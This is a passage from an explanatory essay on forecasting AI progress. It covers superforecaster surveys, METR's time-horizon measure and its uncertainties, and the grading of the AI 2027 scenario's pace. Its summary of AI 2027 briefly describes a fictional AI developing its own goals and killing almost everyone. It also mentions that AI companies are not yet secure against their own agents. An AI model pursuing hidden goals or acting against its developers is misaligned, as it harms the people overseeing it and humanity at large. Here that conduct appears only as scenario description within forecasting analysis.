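One of the best questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems would take basic rights or services away from many people in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Its average value was 3.55% of the oracle's. A well-known bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test scored only 0.27%, so its outcome would have little effect on people's views of extinction.

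Eight superforecasters are a small sample, and most of them were sceptical about AI risk. The scores also depend on people knowing in advance how they would react. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

METR and the institute found a more promising question for a dispute about the speed of AI progress rather than extinction. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Progress meant growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Its speed would have tripled if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

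The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The participants then forecast again, supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, would have given them little new information, because many already expected it by 2027.

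This is not directly comparable with the 5% from the earlier collaboration, because METR reported how close the groups would be if the event happened, while Rosenberg and colleagues also counted the case in which it did not. Still, month-long research projects look like a good test of whether AI R&D automation will speed up progress.

Early questions about AI progress would not settle how faster progress would affect the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling within a year. The median superforecaster gave each event a probability below 0.5%, while the median expert gave each more than 18%, and the gap remained even assuming that progress sped up tenfold. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human level in all areas. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such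 rapid effects. There were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different answers could change the exact medians considerably.

### A panel that answers every month

The tournament took three years to produce its first scores. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks new questions every month, and some resolve within a year. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. According to the report on *Wave 2* (2025), participants included 277 experts (among them computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers), 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public.

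LEAP's early results suggest that its members, like the tournament's participants, underestimate AI. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the hard part then had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

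The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. In one question, respondents forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

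Yet the same panel gave distant dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

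These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave a median probability of 80%. Under that assumption, the experts' median answers also put a 75% chance on arrival by 2065. Someone who held all these median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so their probability would reach 50% between those years. The definition of AGI also sets a much higher bar than the automation of AI research, which some forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect in 2027.

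The question also asked when most panel members would agree that AGI existed, because the institute needs a way to resolve the question. That date can differ from when AGI arrives. Someone might expect AGI in 2035 but expect the panel to recognise it only in 2040. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal found this problem in an earlier question. The institute had reported predictions of the panel's future verdict as if they were predictions of AI progress. It corrected its wording but said that its main findings still held. titotal recommended asking people directly what they expected and asking the scoreable question separately.

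The report measured how panel members' views of AI's impact by 2040 changed. They rated that impact on forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months, without any exercise designed to close it. Most individuals changed little, and 11% lowered their forecast by more than a full level.

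### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

The panels' errors might show only that their members were too cautious about AI. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, offers a comparison with people who expected rapid change. Half of its 421 respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

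| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
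| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These respondents had no consistent bias on benchmarks; they were almost exactly right on two, too high on one and too low on the other two. They did much worse on revenue. The survey gave them a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI estimated that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling even the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

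They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's risk level for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that AI could give non-experts useful help with such weapons. They also expected far more public concern than there was. So a person can forecast test scores well and still misjudge their consequences, even just a year ahead.

For 2026, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project added a question about uplift to those on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion (*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). The uplift question is closer to what the rival camps dispute.

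### Whether a good short-run record earns trust

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the main risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the 38 questions covered several subjects. A good score could come from questions about hydrogen prices or nuclear weapons and indicate little about how well someone understands AI. The AI Digest survey, whose questions were mostly about AI, had similar results. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The group expecting them later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

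Respondents who expected powerful AI sooner tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the difference was too small for a single year's results to favour either group. The reason may be that the two groups, like Barnett and his critics, disagree mainly about what a benchmark score means. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that transformative AI is decades away, disagree in this way.

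There is also little research on whether forecasting skill lasts over longer periods. In the superforecasters' best-known competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts still beat simple base rates 25 years ahead on some slow-changing political questions, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less. Nobody yet knows how well such skill carries over to questions about a new technology and a date in 2100.

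A good short-run record is therefore a reason to trust a forecaster mainly on similar questions. People who keep underestimating what AI can do should probably move their dates for AI R&D automation earlier, since those dates depend on the same abilities. A good record gives much less reason to adopt someone's view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because that also depends on how AI systems will behave and how governments will respond. Similarly, the two groups in the METR pilot nearly agreed about speed once they assumed AI would succeed on month-long projects, but they still disagreed about the consequences.

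The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the Bayes factor in favour of the experts' forecast will be 9. If he doesn't, it will be 0.91/0.99, or about 0.92, which only slightly favours the superforecasters' forecast.

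## The length of tasks AI can complete as a shared measure

Most of the test scores that panels forecast stop being useful within a few years because models reach the top score. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure meant to last longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated each model by its time horizon. This let them plot models released six years apart on one chart and extend the trend into the future. People who expect powerful AI soon and people who doubt it have argued about that trend ever since.

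### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven are machine learning research projects that take about eight hours each. A program scores every task.

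METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates its length.

Next, an AI model attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds. Finally, METR fits a curve to these success rates. METR (2026) gives a formula that can be rewritten as

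probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and METR chooses h and β to match the model's results as closely as possible. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so every doubling of the length divides the odds of success by the same factor. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

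Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 passes through all three points. At eight hours, for example, it gives 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The model's 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is half an hour. With the same h but β = 2, the curve would be steeper. The 80% time horizon would rise to one hour, but the model would complete only 6% of eight-hour tasks.

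METR put GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 50% is an average across tasks, and success rates on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The seven-month trend as a forecast

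Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released from 2019 to 2025 and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. If the trend continued, AI would reach a time horizon of a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

This forecast could be proved wrong well before 2028. When it was made, the end of 2026 was 21 months away. The trend implied that the best model's time horizon would double three times by then, from 50 minutes to a little under seven hours. A plateau at one or two hours would have counted against the trend, and so would a much higher figure.

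Progress turned out to be faster than the trend predicted. Greenblatt (August 2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Yet Greenblatt did not take this as a sign of very fast progress, because there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by that summer, and GPT-5 was far below it.

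In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and corrected 53, which brought the total to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported the following doubling times.

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the old figures for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

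Estimates of the doubling time for time horizons ranged from three months to over six, depending on the start date and the tasks. The new tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the growth trend steeper. METR thought that the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Anyone who bets on a doubling time should therefore specify the set of tasks and the first model to include.

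Individual forecasters also underestimated progress. In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast that AI would complete tasks of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Extending the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's roughly five hours gave somewhat less than 20. By early March METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

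*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, put the new growth rate at about tenfold a year but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep doing so once it used a sizable share of their computing power. Growth had not slowed by 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

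The table shows how far a model with a 27-hour time horizon would be overtaken at each rate.

| After | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 36 hours | 48 hours | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 49 hours | 86 hours | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 89 hours | 272 hours | 3.1 |
| 24 months | 291 hours | about 2,740 hours | 9.4 |

At the faster rate, time horizons would pass a working month in about nine and a half months, around September 2027. At the slower rate, this would take until mid-2028. Whether a year is long enough to tell the two rates apart depends on how precisely time horizons can be measured. METR says its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and the two projections differ by a factor of two after about seven and a half months. Measuring several models on the same tasks would help, since some of the errors would affect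 all of them alike.

### Why both camps use it, and where they disagree

A forecaster who expects powerful AI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2045 may agree that AI will soon pass some well-known test, but they are less likely to agree on how many hours of human work the tasks it can complete next December will take. Hours of human work are also easy to understand, and METR's chart already showed a fairly smooth trend over six years when it was published. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks. Critics also use hours of human work, and much of their case is that the number should be smaller.

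Forecasters disagree about the shape of the curve. METR fits an exponential because it matched the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. People who expect a faster curve point out that humans also fail more often at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI's success rate with that of the people METR tested, instead of requiring 50% at every task length. If people complete only 30% of some very long tasks, an AI that also completes 30% has matched them, though METR's usual measure would count those tasks as beyond its time horizon. An AI that matched people at every length would have an infinite time horizon on the new measure, which steady exponential growth never reaches. The post estimates that AI will reach human-level time horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives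 these human success rates little weight because the people it hired had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

The data so far do not settle whether time horizons are growing faster than exponentially. When GPT-5 came out, one commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took the model's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*. The later fall in the doubling time fits such a curve better, but it also fits a single switch from one steady exponential rate to a faster one.

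The difference between clean and messy work gives sceptics a stronger argument. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals so that a program can score them. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. However, performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on either. METR later found that success rates were substantially lower when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

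In the November report, METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. They rated those of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. The improvement in ratings is real progress, but it can't be converted into a doubling time.

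Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, using METR time horizons estimated from a general index of AI capability. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's models could complete in the company's real work, and 41 times as long as the figure for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolated trend between June and October 2026.

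If the gap stays at 33 times, which is about five doublings, real work would lag behind the chart by 18 months if time horizons double every 3.6 months, or by about three years if they double every seven. That would delay AI R&D automation but not prevent it. If the gap keeps growing, the chart is a poor guide to when that automation will arrive. Kwa and colleagues found no difference in growth between messy and clean tasks up to early 2025, while Naam's figures suggest the gap is growing but cover only a few months at one company. A longer series of measurements on real work would be a good test, because people who trust the trend expect the gap to stay roughly constant and sceptics expect it to widen.

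Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project. In its test on changes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer between 27 minutes and an hour and a half. METR acknowledges this and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An eight-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that AI can replace a day's work by an experienced employee.

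Readers also differ over how reliable AI has to be. A 50% success rate may be enough for a researcher who can check the AI's work and run it again, but it is clearly too low for a system that runs unattended for weeks. For the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% time horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% one, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth. Some jobs need far more than 80% reliability. In the example above, the model with a two-hour time horizon at 50% would have one of 73 seconds at 99%. METR does not publish 99% time horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects them to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% time horizons, which have grown at similar rates.

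### Why the measure weakened as models improved

The measure became less precise just as the forecasts began to diverge. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, warned that most of METR's tasks took people eight hours or less and that models could solve many of them. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by February METR (2026) considered the larger set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost everything in it. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the chart might soon be obsolete.

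Long tasks are scarce partly because timing people on them is expensive. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the tasks longer than a minute, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. At that rate, getting one successful time for a 30-hour task would take about 60 hours of paid work, and people probably fail more often on tasks that long. METR had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its revised set and estimated the lengths of the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

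The effect on the results was large. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate. With an error that large, it would take about a year and a half to distinguish doubling every 7 months from doubling every 3.6 months.

With so few difficult tasks, small choices in the analysis also mattered more. When METR recalculated the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, it fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine learning projects on which the model did especially well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

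METR also found that replacing all the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve the model's record. The logistic curve gives very easy tasks almost no chance of failure, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, and there were too few long tasks to prevent this shift. In March 2026, METR corrected a separate mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by making every curve too shallow. The correction lowered them by up to 20%.

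METR replies that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly lower the recent estimates but leave them within the published intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than the statistics. An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that the trend is more certain than the time horizons themselves. When it allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individuals differ. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis did not test for the possible bias of METR having given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the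 doubling time.

A prediction about how fast time horizons grow is safer than one about a particular number of hours. If every measured time horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, but a bet on whether AI will pass 40 hours by a certain date may be settled in favor of the wrong side.

### Whether any scale of capability has equal units

Even a perfectly measured time horizon might mislead people about how fast AI is improving. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that judging whether progress is speeding up requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property, so although a higher score usually means a better model, it does not show how much better.

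Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's data from 26 AI systems, the difficulty of a task for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily outside that range. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the revised tasks, GPT-4's time horizon was under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025. This probably explains some of the rapid growth in those years. It can't explain the fast growth since then, because each doubling beyond that range is harder.

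Measures that need no human timing have the same problem. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Two general indices of AI capability showed no such acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that the reason might be that models differ in how well they use a long series of outputs, such as written reasoning, which log-perplexity does not measure. METR called this a hypothesis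 and said it had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

Forecasters can still use time horizons to test their forecasts despite Lewis's objection. If one expects a time horizon of 90 hours by a certain date and another expects 270, they can find out who was closer without agreeing that each doubling is an equal improvement. But they need further assumptions to get from those hours to a date for AI R&D automation. Someone who thinks that research depends mainly on judgement could accept a result of 270 hours and barely change their predicted date.

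## AI 2027, a scenario scored by its pace

One way to get from time horizons to a date for AI R&D automation is to write a scenario that describes how more capable AI would change research and puts a date on each step. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) runs from the unreliable AI assistants of mid-2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It gives figures for test scores, revenue and computing power so that people can check the story as time passes. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario on 3 April 2025.

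### The story and its date

Eli Lifland, another of the writers, summarised the plot on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its models make AI software improve 1.5 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. In early 2027 they come close to automating all coding, and China steals the leading model. Over the rest of 2027 each generation of AI helps build the next, until OpenBrain has AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff find signs that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other it slows down for a few months and builds AI that turns out to be safe.

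When the writers published the scenario, 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts (the mode), rather than their median. Asterisk later reported that their medians for AGI at the time were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Lifland explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the work began. His median moved later before publication, but changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

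Scenarios also tend to predict events too early for a statistical reason, which readers raised in the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review of the first six months. Suppose a scenario has five consecutive steps, each of which will most likely take four months but could take much longer, so the average is six. Even if the writer judges each step correctly, a story that gives every step its most likely length will last 20 months, while the expected total is 30. One of AI 2027's writers replied that they had not only strung together the most likely steps, but had also considered whether the whole scenario seemed plausible.

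### Measuring the pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) sets out a four-step method. A forecaster writes a concrete scenario of the future and later checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster measures their pace relative to the scenario, then speeds up or slows down the rest of the scenario to match. This pace multiplier is actual progress divided by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

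In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 0.65. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills the year 2027, so it begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing by the pace gives the new dates:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

This assumes that the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to slow because companies could not keep expanding their computing power and research staff so quickly. After adjusting for this, they got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The pace could also change abruptly. If progress speeds up only once AI can do research without human help, the pace before that point may be a poor guide to when AI will reach it.

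### What the first grading found

The overall figure combined results that differed widely.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Time horizon at 80% success | A path to superhuman coding in March 2027 | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
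| Uplift in AI software research | A steady rise | About the level first assumed for the start of the scenario |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

Several of these results depend on a choice by the grader. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose by 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, a pace of about 0.2 if scores should rise in a straight line. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the same prediction nearly correct, late by "weeks, not months". It counted scores from models that make several attempts in parallel and choose among them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% this way in late September. A reader answered that scores of this kind had risen 12 points in six months, when the scenario required 15 in five, which is a pace of two-thirds. Nobody could settle which figure was right because the scenario had not specified how many attempts a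 model could make.

Time horizons have two pace figures because the AI Futures Project first published a faulty graph. Its April 2025 forecasting model produced many possible paths, and a central one among those that reached superhuman coding in March 2027 matched the scenario's speed. METR's measurements grew 1.04 times as fast as that path. The graph mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and the same measurements grew only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. A reader who relied on the graph would think AI was well behind schedule, though it was slightly ahead of the model's path.

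Uplift's low pace of 0.17 has a different main cause. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of where uplift started. Suppose forecasters believe that uplift is 1.3x today and will reach 1.5x in a year. A year later they find that it is 1.3x, but they also learn that it was really 1.1x at the start. Uplift has risen by 0.2, as predicted, but its pace is zero because progress is measured from the original estimate of 1.3x. The low pace therefore does not show that AI was improving at a sixth of the predicted speed. The revision still matters for the date, because AI has further to go than Lifland and Kokotajlo had thought.

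The method of averaging also affected the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they were much less sure how capable AI would become with a given amount of it. That is a good reason, but the choice shifts the start of the takeoff by about 11 months, from May 2027 at a pace of 0.84 to around April 2028 at 0.58.

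### The August regrading

By August 2026, progress looked closer to the scenario's pace. Lifland and colleagues now put it at 0.7 to 0.9 times that pace, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. At 0.75, the Automated Coder milestone would arrive in mid-2027. They define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

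Some of the apparent improvement may come from changes to the list of predictions. The new list omits the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which was far off, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also has separate uplift estimates for public models and for those that companies use internally.

The scenario's story was less accurate for mid-2026 than for the months before. Its section for early 2026, "Coding Automation", described events well, but in the next one, China's government merged the country's AI projects and gave them enormous computing resources. Lifland and colleagues thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The scenario was about right on the gap between American and Chinese models, which was six months in the story and about seven in reality.

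They also doubted that AI companies had reached the level of security that AI 2027 had predicted for OpenBrain, which was supposed to withstand organised criminals and disloyal staff. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents, a threat that the security classification had not clearly covered.

The scenario's largest numerical error was its prediction that public attention to AI would grow, because the survey chosen to measure it showed no increase. Lifland and colleagues thought that attention had grown and that the survey might have been the wrong choice. Public attention has little to do with how fast AI improves, so it should not affect the date that the pace implies. It matters more for the scenario's account of how society would respond.

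### How the forecasters changed their minds

The group's forecasts moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026. From April to November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Asterisk attributed these changes to events and to improvements in the group's forecasting model. The table shows their subsequent medians for the Automated Coder.

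| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The pace multiplier alone does not explain these moves. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than automated coding, was 2030. The scenario reached that milestone after 23 months, and mid-2030 was 63 months away, so Lifland's median implied an average pace of about 0.37 times the scenario's. The first grading put the actual pace at 0.65, slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland's forecast seemed to require. Yet Lifland's median for automated coding had meanwhile moved to 2032. That later date is consistent with the measured pace only if progress slows or the last steps to automation are harder than the scenario assumed.

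AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained the shift in April. METR's new tasks and new models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become much more useful, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

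Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon the Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons grow at a steady exponential rate, dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. So roughly a third of his shift came from a new judgement about the target, which someone else could have rejected while accepting every measurement.

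The three forecasters in the August update read the same gradings but disagreed about when the Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's ran from January 2027 to January 2050. All three thought it could come very soon, but Lifland and Halstead gave far more weight to obstacles that might delay it for decades.

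### Uplift and revenue as new anchors

Kokotajlo's change of target shows a weakness of forecasts based on time horizons: nobody knows how long a time horizon the Automated Coder needs. In August the group therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. They preferred the one based on coding uplift, because they had a clearer idea of how large a speed-up full automation would bring.

The simplest version subtracts 1 from uplift, since an uplift of 1x means no help at all, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now u, the target is U and the doubling time is d, then

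time to the Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The remainder, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the inputs, as a few alternatives show with the target kept at 20x.

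| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2x, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4x, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on a general index of AI capability, and the forecasters guessed how much a company would earn when it first reached the Automated Coder. Revenue is easier for outsiders to observe than uplift, but it measures coding ability less directly and also depends on the share of its computing power that a company uses to serve customers.

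Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift, revenue and the scenario's pace all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker confirmation than four independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and admitted that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views. One reader also objected that even a large speed-up for human coders does not show that AI can work without them. The group's full model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task, which a sceptic would dispute.

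### What outsiders made of the scenario

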